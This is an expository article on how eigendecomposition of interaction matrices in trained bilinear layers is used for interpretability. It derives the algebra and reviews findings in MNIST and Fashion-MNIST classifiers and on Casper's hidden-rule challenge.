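# What eigendecomposition found in trained bilinear networks, and which findings needed tensors

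## Bilinear layers, interaction matrices and their eigenvectors

A bilinear layer is a neural network component that forms two linear projections of an input vector x, Wx and Vx, and multiplies them element by element, written (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). An output matrix P then usually mixes the products. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings, took an interest in the layer because each of its outputs is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of two input entries. Mathematicians have understood quadratic forms since the nineteenth century, mainly through the eigenvectors of symmetric matrices.

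From 2024 on, researchers computed the eigenvectors of interaction matrices in trained image classifiers, small language models and a maze-solving agent, and reported finding pen strokes, overfitted pixels and a small circuit for negation. They usually describe the method using third-order tensors, which are arrays of numbers with three indices. A few lines of algebra largely settle whether the findings needed tensors.

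A bilinear layer is a simplified gated linear unit (GLU). An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A GLU instead multiplies two projections of its input together after passing one of them, the "gate", through a nonlinear function. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the GLU with a sigmoid gate and also tested it without the sigmoid, which gives the bilinear layer. On a standard language-modelling benchmark, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was more than 40 points lower with bilinear layers than with purely linear ones, and another 20 points lower with the full GLU.

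Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several of these layers in a transformer, holding parameters and computation equal. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with the bilinear layer and 1.636 with SwiGLU, a GLU whose gate uses a smooth relative of ReLU. Each figure comes from a single run, but in repeated shorter runs the bilinear layer beat ReLU by several times the run-to-run spread. SwiGLU became the usual choice in large models, including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). There is no settled explanation of why gating helps. Shazeer credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theory as poorly understood.

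Dropping the gate raises the loss slightly, at least in small models. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* by training a six-layer transformer of about 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. With the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU. With the same training time, the bilinear model reached 1.337 and SwiGLU reached 1.336.

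### From one neuron to an interaction matrix

Take a single entry of the element-wise product, that is, one neuron. It has two weight vectors: w, a row of W, and v, the matching row of V. Its value is (w·x)(v·x). Since w·x is the same number as xᵀw, the product can be regrouped:

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

Here wvᵀ is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j, wᵢvⱼ, multiplies xᵢxⱼ. The neuron's output is the weighted sum of these products over all pairs of input entries.

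A layer has many neurons, and the output matrix P combines them. Collecting everything gives one array with an index k for the output and indices i and j for the two inputs:

Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₐ Pₖₐ Wₐᵢ Vₐⱼ

where a runs over the neurons. This is the bilinear tensor. For each output k it contains one slice, a matrix of the same kind as wvᵀ.

The quantity of interest is usually a combination of outputs rather than a single coordinate. In a digit classifier, for instance, some direction u in the layer's output space raises the score of the digit 5. The sum of the slices, weighted by the entries of u, is a single matrix Q, and the output along u is xᵀQx.

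Computing the same matrix doesn't require the tensor. Let c = Pᵀu, so that cₐ is the weight of neuron a's contribution to u. The weighted sum of slices is then Wᵀ diag(c) V, where diag(c) is the diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are those of c. This also takes less computation and memory. In the story model, where the layer maps 512 inputs to 512 outputs through 2,048 neurons, the full tensor would hold about 134 million numbers, while the weights hold about 3 million and the matrix for one direction holds 262,144.

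The last step is to make the matrix symmetric, which doesn't change the output. The entries in row i, column j and row j, column i both multiply xᵢxⱼ, so only their sum affects the output and we can replace both with their average. Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part (M + Mᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (M − Mᵀ)/2. Since Aᵀ = −A and a number equals its own transpose, xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx, so xᵀAx is zero. The symmetric part is the interaction matrix Q, and the output along u is exactly xᵀQx.

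### The eigenvectors and what each contributes

An eigenvector of Q is a direction that Q only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor. The spectral theorem guarantees that a real symmetric matrix with d rows has d eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d at right angles to one another, each of length one, with real eigenvalues. (The letter v does double duty in this literature, for a row of V and for an eigenvector.) Hence Q = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ, and putting x on both sides gives

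xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each term λ(v·x)² is an eigenvector activation, and the terms add up exactly to the layer's output along u. This decomposition is attractive because each term involves only one eigenvector, whereas in the original coordinates every input entry can interact with every other.

Replacing v by −v doesn't change the term, because (−v·x)² = (v·x)². When an eigenvector is shown as a picture, it is therefore arbitrary which parts are positive and which are negative, and only the sign of λ determines whether the term raises or lowers the output. Matches to opposite parts also cancel. If v = (1, −1)/√2, the input (1, 0) matches the positive part and (0, 1) matches the negative part, and both give (v·x)² = 1/2. The input (1, 1) matches both parts and gives zero. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. One eigenvector can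 thus respond to two quite different patterns, so a single label for it can mislead.

People who use the method nearly always go on to truncate, keeping the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value and dropping the rest. This gives the best entry-by-entry approximation to Q possible with that number of eigenvectors, but not necessarily the best approximation to the outputs, even when the spectrum is low-rank, with only a few large eigenvalues. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue contributes little if real inputs rarely point along it, and many small eigenvalues of the same sign can add up. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the mean squared error from truncation is twice the sum of the squared dropped eigenvalues, plus the square of their sum. Dropping a hundred eigenvalues of 0.01 each gives an error of 0.02 from the first term and 1 from the second,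 so nearly all of the error is a constant shift in the output.

Biases, the constants that many layers add to their projections, fit into the same scheme. With biases b and c, one neuron computes (w·x + b)(v·x + c). Append a constant 1 to the input, append b to w and c to v, and the neuron is again a plain product of two projections, now of a vector one entry longer. (The 2024 paper prints the second bias in both places, an evident slip.) Multiplied out, the neuron is

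(w·x)(v·x) + c(w·x) + b(v·x) + bc

so biases supply the linear and constant terms that a bare bilinear layer lacks. A bare layer gives x and −x the same output; with biases it need not. An eigenvector of the enlarged matrix has one extra entry, β, and its activation is λ(v·x + β)². Most of the models in this literature have no biases, since Pearce and colleagues found that leaving them out did no harm outside one toy task.

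### One neuron, two eigenvalues

For a single neuron the spectrum has a closed form. The symmetric part of wvᵀ is (wvᵀ + vwᵀ)/2, which sends every vector perpendicular to both w and v to zero. All but two of its eigenvalues are therefore zero, and those two are

(w·v + |w||v|)/2 and (w·v − |w||v|)/2

Alfakih (2016), in *On Yielding and Jointly Yielding Entries of Euclidean Distance Matrices*, proves the rule, without the factor of one half, as a lemma for a geometry problem. One can check it directly by scaling w and v to length one, since their sum and difference are then the eigenvectors. Because |w·v| is at most |w||v|, the first eigenvalue is never negative and the second is never positive. If w and v are parallel, one eigenvalue is zero and the neuron is a single square, with a plus or minus sign. Otherwise the neuron has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, which are equal in size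 when w and v are perpendicular.

The smallest example is w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), a neuron that multiplies the first input entry by the second. Here wvᵀ has a single 1 in its upper right corner. Symmetrising moves half of it to the lower left, and the eigenvalues are (0 ± 1)/2, or ±0.5. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 for +0.5 and (1, −1)/√2 for −0.5. For the input x = (3, 1):

- the positive eigenvector contributes 0.5 × (4/√2)² = 0.5 × 8 = 4
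- the negative eigenvector contributes −0.5 × (2/√2)² = −0.5 × 2 = −1

The sum is 3, which matches the product 3 × 1. Truncating to one eigenvector would work poorly here because the two eigenvalues have equal magnitude, and keeping only the positive one gives 4 instead of 3.

*CP-MLPs* (Arefin, Heidari and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a quadratic form Q has n₊ positive and n₋ negative eigenvalues, the smallest number of bilinear neurons that can produce it is max(n₊, n₋). Each neuron supplies at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. A form with three positive eigenvalues and one negative therefore needs three neurons, even though two neurons can together produce four nonzero eigenvalues.

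The proof is short. To see that max(n₊, n₋) neurons are enough, pair each positive eigenvector q, with eigenvalue λ, with a negative one p, with eigenvalue −μ. A neuron with weight vectors √λ q + √μ p and √λ q − √μ p produces exactly that pair, and each leftover eigenvector gets a neuron of its own. To see that fewer will not do, use the identity

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)²

which turns m neurons into m squares with a plus sign and m with a minus sign. Suppose Q had more than m positive eigenvalues. Their eigenvectors would span a space of more than m dimensions, and some nonzero x in that space would be perpendicular to all m of the directions with a plus sign. At that x only the minus terms are left, so the output is zero or negative, yet everywhere in that space except at the origin it has to be positive. The same argument with the signs exchanged covers n₋. Arefin and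 colleagues also trained small networks on targets with eight input dimensions and six different mixtures of signs. With one neuron too few the error stayed close to that of a constant guess, and at the predicted width it fell to machine precision.

By the theorem, a layer with m neurons can have at most m positive and m negative eigenvalues for any one direction u, so a narrow layer has a low-rank spectrum by construction. The story model's layer has 2,048 neurons for 512 inputs, so its architecture imposes no such limit. If its spectra are low-rank, the cause is training or the choice of u. The theorem's bound includes every nonzero eigenvalue, however small, so it doesn't show how many of them matter.

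### Where the programme came from

Shazeer traces the bilinear layer, through the GLU paper, to Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton's 2007 language models. Work on interpreting its weights began with Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. After conversations with Trenton Bricken, Sharkey was looking for layers that higher-order tensors could describe. Part of the motive was a gap in an earlier mathematical framework for transformers by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, which covered attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between words) but not the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters. Sharkey wrote the bilinear layer as a tensor, extended the framework to a one-layer transformer that included it, and pointed out that the layer's outputs are sums of pairwise interactions between input features. In an ordinary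 layer, by contrast, one feature's contribution can depend on all the others at once.

Sharkey made three openly speculative suggestions for analysing the weights: studying the largest coefficients of B, applying a higher-order version of the singular value decomposition (a standard way to factor a matrix into ranked parts), or looking for the features that the multiplication changes most. Sharkey did not suggest taking the eigenvectors of one interaction matrix.

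In June 2024, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg turned the description into a working method in *Weight-based Decomposition*. They noted that tensor techniques typically begin by flattening the tensor into a matrix, and proposed reducing it with a vector u instead, because u can be something a person already understands, such as the direction for a digit. Their longer paper of October 2024, written with Jose Oramas and Sharkey, took the method further in language models, where the June paper had reported only preliminary experiments. In 2026, *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* built the same Q, calling it a task-specific interaction operator, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* extended the idea of reading geometry from quadratic weights to networks that decompose another model's activations.

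### A test for whether a result needed the tensor

This history makes it easy to credit the tensor with eigenvector results that didn't need it. A result belongs to single-matrix algebra if someone who had only written the output as xᵀQx could have found it, using the weights, a direction u, and the ability to symmetrise a matrix and take its eigenvectors. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) in effect takes this approach, going from one output written as xᵀAx to the sum of λ(v·x)² in two lines, without a tensor. Q can even be found without the weights, because it is half the matrix of second derivatives of the output along u.

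Passing the test does not make a finding less important. The spectral theorem guarantees that a digit classifier's Q has eigenvectors, but not that they will look like pen strokes. Researchers had to compute and inspect them to find that out. Ten eigendecompositions for ten digits are still single-matrix algebra as long as none of them uses another digit's matrix.

A joint decomposition uses the interaction matrices of several outputs at once, and can be used to answer questions that can't be answered from any single Q. Consider a layer with two outputs, x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂². The eigenvectors of the first are the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, while those of the second are the coordinate axes, so no single set of perpendicular directions diagonalises both matrices. Each output needs only one neuron by itself, but the pair needs two. Finding a common set of parts for the whole layer, or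 ranking output directions without a given u, requires working with all the slices together. Sharkey's higher-order singular value decomposition does this, and some other tensor decompositions are unique under conditions where matrix factorisations are not.

A cross-layer decomposition combines the weights of several layers. Two bilinear layers in sequence compute a polynomial of degree four in the original input, so xᵀQx no longer describes the output. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues instead worked backward through the layers, using each eigenvector found in the later layer as the output direction u for the layer before it. Each step uses only single-matrix algebra, but the combined result depends on how the layers' weights interact, and no single layer's Q contains that information.

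Sharkey's search for tensor-friendly layers is a large part of why interpretability researchers were studying bilinear layers at all. Without it, the eigenvector results might have come some years later, though deriving them doesn't require tensors. The neuron-count theorem doesn't require them for bilinear layers either. Arefin and colleagues present it as part of a tensor-rank theory, and their results for polynomials of degree three and above do concern higher-order tensors. But the proof for the quadratic case, which covers bilinear layers, uses one symmetric matrix and the signs of its eigenvalues.

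## Strokes and edges in digit and clothing classifiers

The clearest pictures in this literature come from small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues trained them on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same number of images of ten kinds of clothing. All the images are greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels, and each collection reserves 10,000 for testing.

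Each classifier has three parts. An embedding matrix E turns the 784 pixel values of an image z into 512 numbers, x = Ez. The bilinear layer forms 512 products from x. The classification head, a final matrix, combines these products into one score for each of the ten classes, and the highest score is the prediction. The digit classifier gets about 98% of test images right. The workshop paper of June 2024 used the same design with a width of 300 instead of 512. In both papers the researchers added random noise during training, which makes the pictures of the eigenvectors much cleaner.

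The head has one row per class, and each row serves as an output direction u. The digit classifier therefore has ten interaction matrices, each with 512 eigenvalues.

An eigenvector v of one of these matrices is a list of 512 numbers in the embedding's coordinates, which mean nothing to the eye. But the embedding is linear, so

v·x = v·(Ez) = (Eᵀv)·z

and Eᵀv has 784 entries, one per pixel. Shown as an image, with blue for positive entries and red for negative ones, it is the pattern that the eigenvector activation compares with the input. This step involves no approximation.

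The eigendecomposition depends on a choice of coordinates. The eigenvectors are at right angles in the 512-dimensional space, but their pictures need not be. Inserting an invertible matrix after E and undoing it inside W and V would leave the classifier's scores unchanged, but would generally change the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Q. Taking the eigenvectors of the pixel-space matrix EᵀQE would remove this ambiguity.

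### What the pictures show

For every digit, the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue either resembles a typical example of the digit or emphasises one of its curves. For the 5, the top two positive eigenvectors both respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of the digit, at slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. The top eigenvector for the 2 matches the lower part of the digit, and the second eigenvector for the 6 matches the whole digit.

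How often whole digits appear among the leading eigenvectors depends partly on how one ranks them. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues ranked them by average activation instead of eigenvalue. The leading eigenvectors for 0, 2, 3 and 6 then resembled the full digit, while those for 4 and 5 showed parts. They point out that this ranking favours eigenvectors that look like complete digits, because a complete digit overlaps more with the input.

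On clothing, the eigenvectors are more local, concentrating on the neck and sleeves of shirts, pullovers and coats, and on the gap between trouser legs. Pearce and colleagues describe them as edge detectors and attribute this to the squaring. A single eigenvector can respond to a contrast between neighbouring regions without responding to an evenly bright patch that covers both. For example, if an eigenvector is positive on the trouser legs and negative on the gap between them, trousers overlap only with the positive part, and the squared overlap is large. A dress is bright in both regions, so the positive and negative contributions cancel.

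Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues lower a class's score. Pearce and colleagues found them less intuitive than the positive ones, but many show a stroke that would turn the digit into another one. An image containing the pattern in the top negative eigenvector of the 4 would most likely be a 9. One negative eigenvector of the 5 shows an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have its horizontal stroke.

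In all four spectra the paper gives, for the digits 2, 4, 5 and 6, the eigenvalue largest in magnitude is negative. The largest positive eigenvalue is 0.14 or 0.15 in each case, and the most negative one ranges from −0.15 for the 2 to −0.22 for the 4. The galleries of one picture per class still show positive eigenvectors.

### Patterns that resist a single label

In the workshop model, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect the top negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel most of this effect. This is plausible, since a 4 has such a line and a 1 doesn't. Neither eigenvector detects 1s on its own, so a label based only on the top positive eigenvector's picture and eigenvalue would misdescribe how it behaves on real images.

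Another positive eigenvector for the 1 contains two 1s with different slants, one in its positive part and one in its negative part. A short calculation shows how this can happen even when a layer has a separate detector for each slant. Let a and b be two patterns of length one that overlap by r = a·b, and let the score be the sum of their squared matches, so that Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ. Then

Q(a + b) = (1 + r)(a + b) and Q(a − b) = (1 − r)(a − b)

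The eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two patterns, not the patterns themselves. Two overlapping slants can't both be eigenvectors of one matrix with different eigenvalues, because such eigenvectors must be at right angles. If the overlap is positive, the sum has the larger eigenvalue and looks like a blurred average. The difference comes next and shows one slant in blue and the other in red.

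Pearce and colleagues list both problems as limitations and expect them to be worse in language models. Any one input to a language model contains only a few of the many possible features, so a single eigenvector can combine several that rarely occur together.

### Two predictions taken apart

The eigenvector activations add up exactly to the score, so one can split an individual prediction into each eigenvector's contribution. Pearce and colleagues did this for two test images.

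The first was a badly drawn 5 that the network classified correctly. The positive eigenvectors hardly helped, because the image matched those for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The strongest negative activation for 5 was only −0.72, while those for the other two digits were −2.09 and −2.51, so the network reached the right answer mostly by lowering the scores of the wrong ones. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in a deeper classifier of house numbers, where a 3 resembled a 9. A feature for 9 made the largest positive contribution of all, but many small negative contributions brought the score for 9 just below the score for 3.

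The other image was a 2 that the network misread as a 7. Its top stroke was unusually horizontal and its slanted stroke unusually steep. The strongest positive activation for the 7 was 4.67, while no eigenvector for the 2 or the 8 had an activation above 1.81. Negative contributions were small, none beyond −0.87. The eigenvectors for the 2 respond mainly to a curved top and a line along the bottom, and this image had only part of each.

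The arithmetic in these explanations is exact, but the description in terms of strokes is a human interpretation of the pictures, and two images can't show how often such interpretations work. The eigenvectors for a single class are also partly arbitrary, because only differences between scores affect the prediction. Adding the same matrix to all ten interaction matrices would change their eigenvectors but not the predictions. To explain why the network chose 7 over 2, one could instead decompose the difference between the two matrices, an option Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) mention in *Bilinear Decomposition*, a web summary of their work. The difference is also a single symmetric matrix, so decomposing it takes only single-matrix algebra.

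### How many eigenvectors the classifier needs

Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are large enough to matter. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues kept the ten eigenvalues with the largest absolute values for each digit and discarded the other 290. Accuracy fell by less than 1%, and the drop shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more eigenvalues.

In the longer paper, Pearce and colleagues write that a handful of eigenvectors is enough to reduce the drop in accuracy to 0.01%, which would be a single image out of 10,000 test images. This figure is hard to interpret because they don't define "a handful" and the lowest mark on the accompanying graph is 0.1%. It may be a fraction printed as a percentage, in which case the drop would be 1% and agree with the workshop paper. The safer claim is that about ten eigenvectors per digit recover nearly all of the accuracy. This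 holds across layer widths from 30 to 1,000, and the first few eigenvectors give similar accuracy at every width.

Some robustness to truncation follows from algebra. Suppose every dropped eigenvalue is at most ε in size. The change in the score is the sum of the dropped terms λ(v·x)², and since the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one, the squares (v·x)² add up to at most |x|². So

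|change in score| ≤ ε|x|²

for any input whatever. If the winning class leads every other by more than 2ε|x|², truncating all ten matrices in this way can't change the prediction.

For these models, the bound is too weak to explain the result. The positive eigenvalues for the digit 5 start at 0.14 and fall to about 0.10 by the fourth. If we keep only a few, ε can still be close to 0.10, so the bound allows the score to change by nearly 0.10|x|². The top positive eigenvector can contribute at most 0.14|x|². The worst case requires an image that lies almost entirely along the dropped directions, and digit images evidently don't. Either they overlap little with those directions, or the many small positive and negative terms largely cancel. Algebra guarantees neither, so the truncated classifier's accuracy depends on both the trained weights and the images.

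### Agreement between training runs

Pearce and colleagues trained each model five times from different starting weights to check whether the pictures were accidents of one training run. They compared eigenvectors of the same rank using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are identical up to scale and 0 when they are at right angles. For the top eigenvector, the average similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9 across model widths and was generally higher in wider models.

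In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues used a looser comparison, matching each positive eigenvector of a width-300 model with the most similar eigenvector of any rank in another model. Between models of equal width, the similarity was about 0.9 for the top five or so eigenvectors per digit. With a model of width 30, it was still 0.5 to 0.6 for the top ones.

A cosine of 0.55, or an angle of 57 degrees, is well above the cosine of about 0.04 typical of two random directions in 784 dimensions, and the matched pictures for the digit 3 look alike. But random directions are too easy a baseline, because all digits occupy the middle of the image and the eigenvectors of different digits also overlap noticeably. A fairer test would measure how much better one model's eigenvector for 3 matches another model's eigenvector for 3 than the one for 8.

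*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, by a separate group, repeated the procedure on a layer with a mild nonlinear gate. The top eigenvectors again resembled digits and clothes. Over five runs, their similarity to the eigenvectors of a plain bilinear layer was at least 0.95 for the most important ones and at least 0.5 for the rest. Because of the gate, the score is not exactly a quadratic form, so these eigenvectors describe the weights but only approximate what the layer computes. The result is still useful evidence that the patterns don't depend on one team's code or on the exact architecture.

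Comparing single eigenvectors can also understate agreement between runs. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny change in Q can rotate their eigenvectors far within the plane they span while barely changing the scores. The digit 5 has positive eigenvalues of 0.11 and 0.10, so two runs could compute almost the same function and still have eigenvectors that look different at those ranks.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called tensor similarity, which avoids this problem by comparing complete functions. For two symmetric matrices A and B, the measure is based on 2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This expression is the average product of the two outputs over standard normal inputs. After scaling, the measure equals 1 only when one output is a positive multiple of the other. The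 measure uses tensors for deep networks, but it needs only two symmetric matrices for one digit's score in a one-layer classifier.

### Why training would favour class-typical patterns

The training rule plausibly explains the strokes, which the spectral theorem can't do. The argument below is derived from the standard classifier loss, not from experiments.

That loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Write pₖ for the probability it assigns to class k, and let yₖ be 1 if k is correct and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class k is pₖ − yₖ. The score is xᵀQₖx, and its derivative with respect to the entry of Qₖ in row i, column j is xᵢxⱼ. The gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix is therefore

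Σ (pₖ − yₖ) xxᵀ

summed over the training images. Gradient descent moves Qₖ the opposite way. It adds xxᵀ for every image of class k, with weight 1 − pₖ, and subtracts xxᵀ for every other image, with weight pₖ.

At the start of training, all ten probabilities are about 0.1. If the classes are equally common, the first step is proportional to Cₖ − C_rest, where Cₖ is the average of xxᵀ over images of class k and C_rest is the average over the other nine classes. For any direction v, vᵀCₖv is the average of (v·x)² over class k. Eigenvectors of Cₖ − C_rest with large positive eigenvalues are therefore patterns that match images of class k better than other images, while those with large negative eigenvalues match the other images better.

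Later in training, the images contribute in different proportions. A clear 4 contributes almost nothing because the network already gives it a probability near 1, while a 9 that the network half mistakes for a 4 still contributes strongly, with a minus sign. Most of the change to the matrix for the 4 now comes from images near the border with another class, where one would expect to find a stroke that turns a 4 into a 9.

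Training adjusts W, V and the head rather than Q itself, but this seems to strengthen the tendency. Take a neuron with weight vectors w and v that contributes to the score with a positive weight c, and let M be the matrix that gradient descent would add to Q. A small step moves w along cMv and v along cMw, so w + v moves along cM(w + v) and w − v moves along −cM(w − v). Over many steps, w + v grows fastest along the most positive eigenvector of M, and w − v along the most negative one. The neuron's output is ¼((w + v)·x)² − ¼((w − v)·x)², so it ends up adding the input's squared dot product with a class-typical pattern and subtracting its squared dot product with an untypical one. The leading eigenvectors grow faster than the rest, which would also help to explain the low-rank spectra. The real process is messier, because M keeps changing, each neuron contributes to ten class scores at once,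 and the optimiser used for these models rescales its steps.

There is good evidence that the patterns are already in the data. In *Discriminative Features via Generalized Eigenvectors*, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2013) computed Cᵢ, the average of xxᵀ over images of digit i, from the MNIST pixels without training a network. For each pair of digits, they looked for directions v that maximise the average of (v·x)² on one digit divided by its average on the other. The solutions satisfy Cᵢv = λCⱼv, which generalises the ordinary eigenvector equation. For 3 against 2, they found patterns that pick out the round strokes of the 3 and avoid the areas where the two digits overlap. For 8 against 0, most of the patterns had positive and negative strokes that cancel on a round shape. For 4 against 9, the pattern cancelled the bar that closes the top of a 9. A simple classifier using these features made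 108 errors on the 10,000 test images.

Karampatziakis and Mineiro wrote their statistics as a third-order tensor, remarked that it is "simply a collection" of one matrix per class, and worked with the matrices. Likewise, every picture, truncation and comparison described above for the bilinear classifiers uses one class's matrix at a time, or the difference of two.

Training on data with recognisable patterns does not guarantee recognisable weights. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares two purely linear digit classifiers that differed only in their loss. Their accuracy was nearly identical, at 92.50% with the usual loss and 92.49% with the alternative, but the weights looked like average digits only with the alternative, which is built around a centre for each class. A bilinear layer trained with noise produces recognisable digits without such a loss, though this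 was not certain beforehand.

The general character of the eigenvectors was predictable, at least in hindsight. But Pearce and colleagues had to train networks to learn that ten eigenvectors per digit would account for nearly all of the accuracy, that separate runs would produce similar eigenvectors, and that the network would often split a digit into strokes when it could have used a single averaged shape. They also learned from the trained networks how prominent the negative eigenvectors were. The gradient argument gives a reason to expect negative eigenvectors, but not that the eigenvalue largest in magnitude would be negative in all four published spectra.

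## A test with a known answer: recovering a hidden labelling rule

Nobody knows what a digit classifier's weights ought to contain, so it is hard to say whether an eigenvector that looks like a pen stroke is the right answer. Pearce and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by training a bilinear network on labels that follow a short, known rule, so one can check the eigenvectors against that rule.

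The rule comes from a puzzle that Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set in February 2023. Casper invented a rule that splits the MNIST images into two classes of about equal size, trained a small convolutional network on the labels, and published the network without the rule. Contestants had to recover the rule and explain how the network computed it. According to *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper set the puzzle because interpretability researchers tended to pick their own models and tasks, and a puzzle set by someone else takes that choice away.

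The rule compares each image with one particular handwritten 1, the target. It uses the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Images at a small or a large distance from the target get the label True, and those at a medium distance get False. (Casper's labels were 1 and 0, which are easy to confuse with digits.)

### How the original network was solved

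Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle that spring. They had the MNIST images but not the labels. They also had four hints: there were two classes, the network got 95.58% of test images right, the rule was simple, and the target image "may be helpful". The basic solution took them about 24 working hours.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, started from the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. They found that two directions covered about 90% of the variation in its activations. The images formed a V when plotted along these two directions, with the False images at the corner. They then generated, for each neuron, an input that activates it strongly. Many of these looked like a 1 or like a 1 with black and white swapped. The target from the hint lay at the far end of one arm of the V. The real image furthest along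 the other arm was a 0, which didn't help, but the complement of the target (one minus each pixel value) matched that arm's direction.

After some trial and error, they found a formula that subtracts mid-grey from the target and takes the dot product of the result with the image. The label is False if the dot product falls in a middle band and True otherwise. The formula matched the network on 96.2% of images.

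Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also explained the mechanism. Of the 200 neurons, 48 respond to the target, 31 respond to its complement and 121 do nothing useful. Every neuron that matters pushes the output towards True, so False is the default. When they held the 48 target detectors at their lowest activation, performance on target-like images fell to chance, while performance on complement-like images barely changed. Disabling the 31 complement detectors had the opposite effect. In a stricter test, they swapped activations between images that their explanation treats as equivalent, and 93 to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

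This is a thorough solution, and such solutions were rare. Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2024 that MNIST networks were harder to understand than they had expected once there was a hidden layer. But the image hint helped a lot. Casper later regretted giving it, because one person used it to find the rule just by playing with the network, without any interpretability.

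### The bilinear version

Pearce and colleagues trained a new network, with a bilinear layer, on the same kind of task. The network has two outputs, True and False, and they decomposed the difference between the two outputs' interaction matrices. With only two classes, this difference matrix describes the whole decision apart from the biases, so the experiment uses only single-matrix algebra.

The spectrum consistently had one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest at or close to zero. The top eigenvector shows the target, with the stroke in one colour and its surroundings in the other. Pearce and colleagues report that this eigenvector is enough to do the task. They also show two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues, one positive and one negative, which seem to sharpen the decision boundary to fit the training images. The negative one appears to penalise diagonal structures, which are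 not part of the rule. Both disappear with stronger regularisation, which discourages the network from fitting accidental details during training.

The main caveat is that nobody decomposed Casper's network, and Pearce and colleagues say their method doesn't work on its architecture. They emphasise that, unlike the earlier solution, theirs needs neither the dataset nor a hint. This is true of the eigendecomposition, but training the new network takes images and labels, and the original contestants had no labels. One could instead label images with Casper's network and train a bilinear network to imitate it. That might reveal the rule, but not the 48 and 31 detector neurons that compute it in the original.

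### Why one eigenvector is enough

Let t be the target and z an image, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Subtract mid-grey from the target to get p = t − ½. Doing the same to the complement gives

(1 − t) − ½ = −(t − ½) = −p

so the two patterns are exact opposites. If y = z − ½ is the centred image, then (p·y)² has the same large value at the target and at its complement, and a smaller value for an image that matches about half the pixels of each. The matrix of this quadratic form is ppᵀ, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is |p|², with p itself as the eigenvector up to scale.

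The original network needed two groups of neurons because each group responds to only one side. Squaring covers both sides at once and produces a parabola instead of the V.

The actual labels are slightly more complicated. Handwritten digits and the target are both mostly black, so even a digit that the rule counts as complement-like agrees with the target on most pixels. On a scale where white is 1, the band that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found runs from s = −67.9 to s = −30.4, where s = p·z is the dot product with the uncentred image. If the target is purely black and white, s is half the ink on the target's stroke minus half the ink elsewhere. An image is therefore False when the ink off the stroke exceeds the ink on it by the equivalent of 61 to 136 white pixels. Thin digits that overlap the stroke fall on one side of the band, while digits with a lot of ink elsewhere fall on the other.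 This explains why the furthest image on the second arm was a 0.

A rule with two thresholds on one dot product is exactly quadratic:

(s + 67.9)(s + 30.4) = (s + 49.2)² − 18.7²

The product on the left is positive outside the band and negative inside it. A single bilinear neuron computes this product if its two weight vectors both equal p and its biases are 67.9 and 30.4, so one neuron could implement the whole rule.

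### What the biases do

The biases have two effects, both visible on the right-hand side of the formula. The 49.2 moves the bottom of the parabola to the middle of the band, and the 18.7² sets how far from the middle an image must be to count as True. Centring the parabola on mid-grey would not work for this dataset. If the target is less than 30% white, as any ordinary handwritten 1 is, p·y is positive at both edges of the band, so a threshold on (p·y)² could separate the target-like images from the rest but could not also pick out the complement-like ones.

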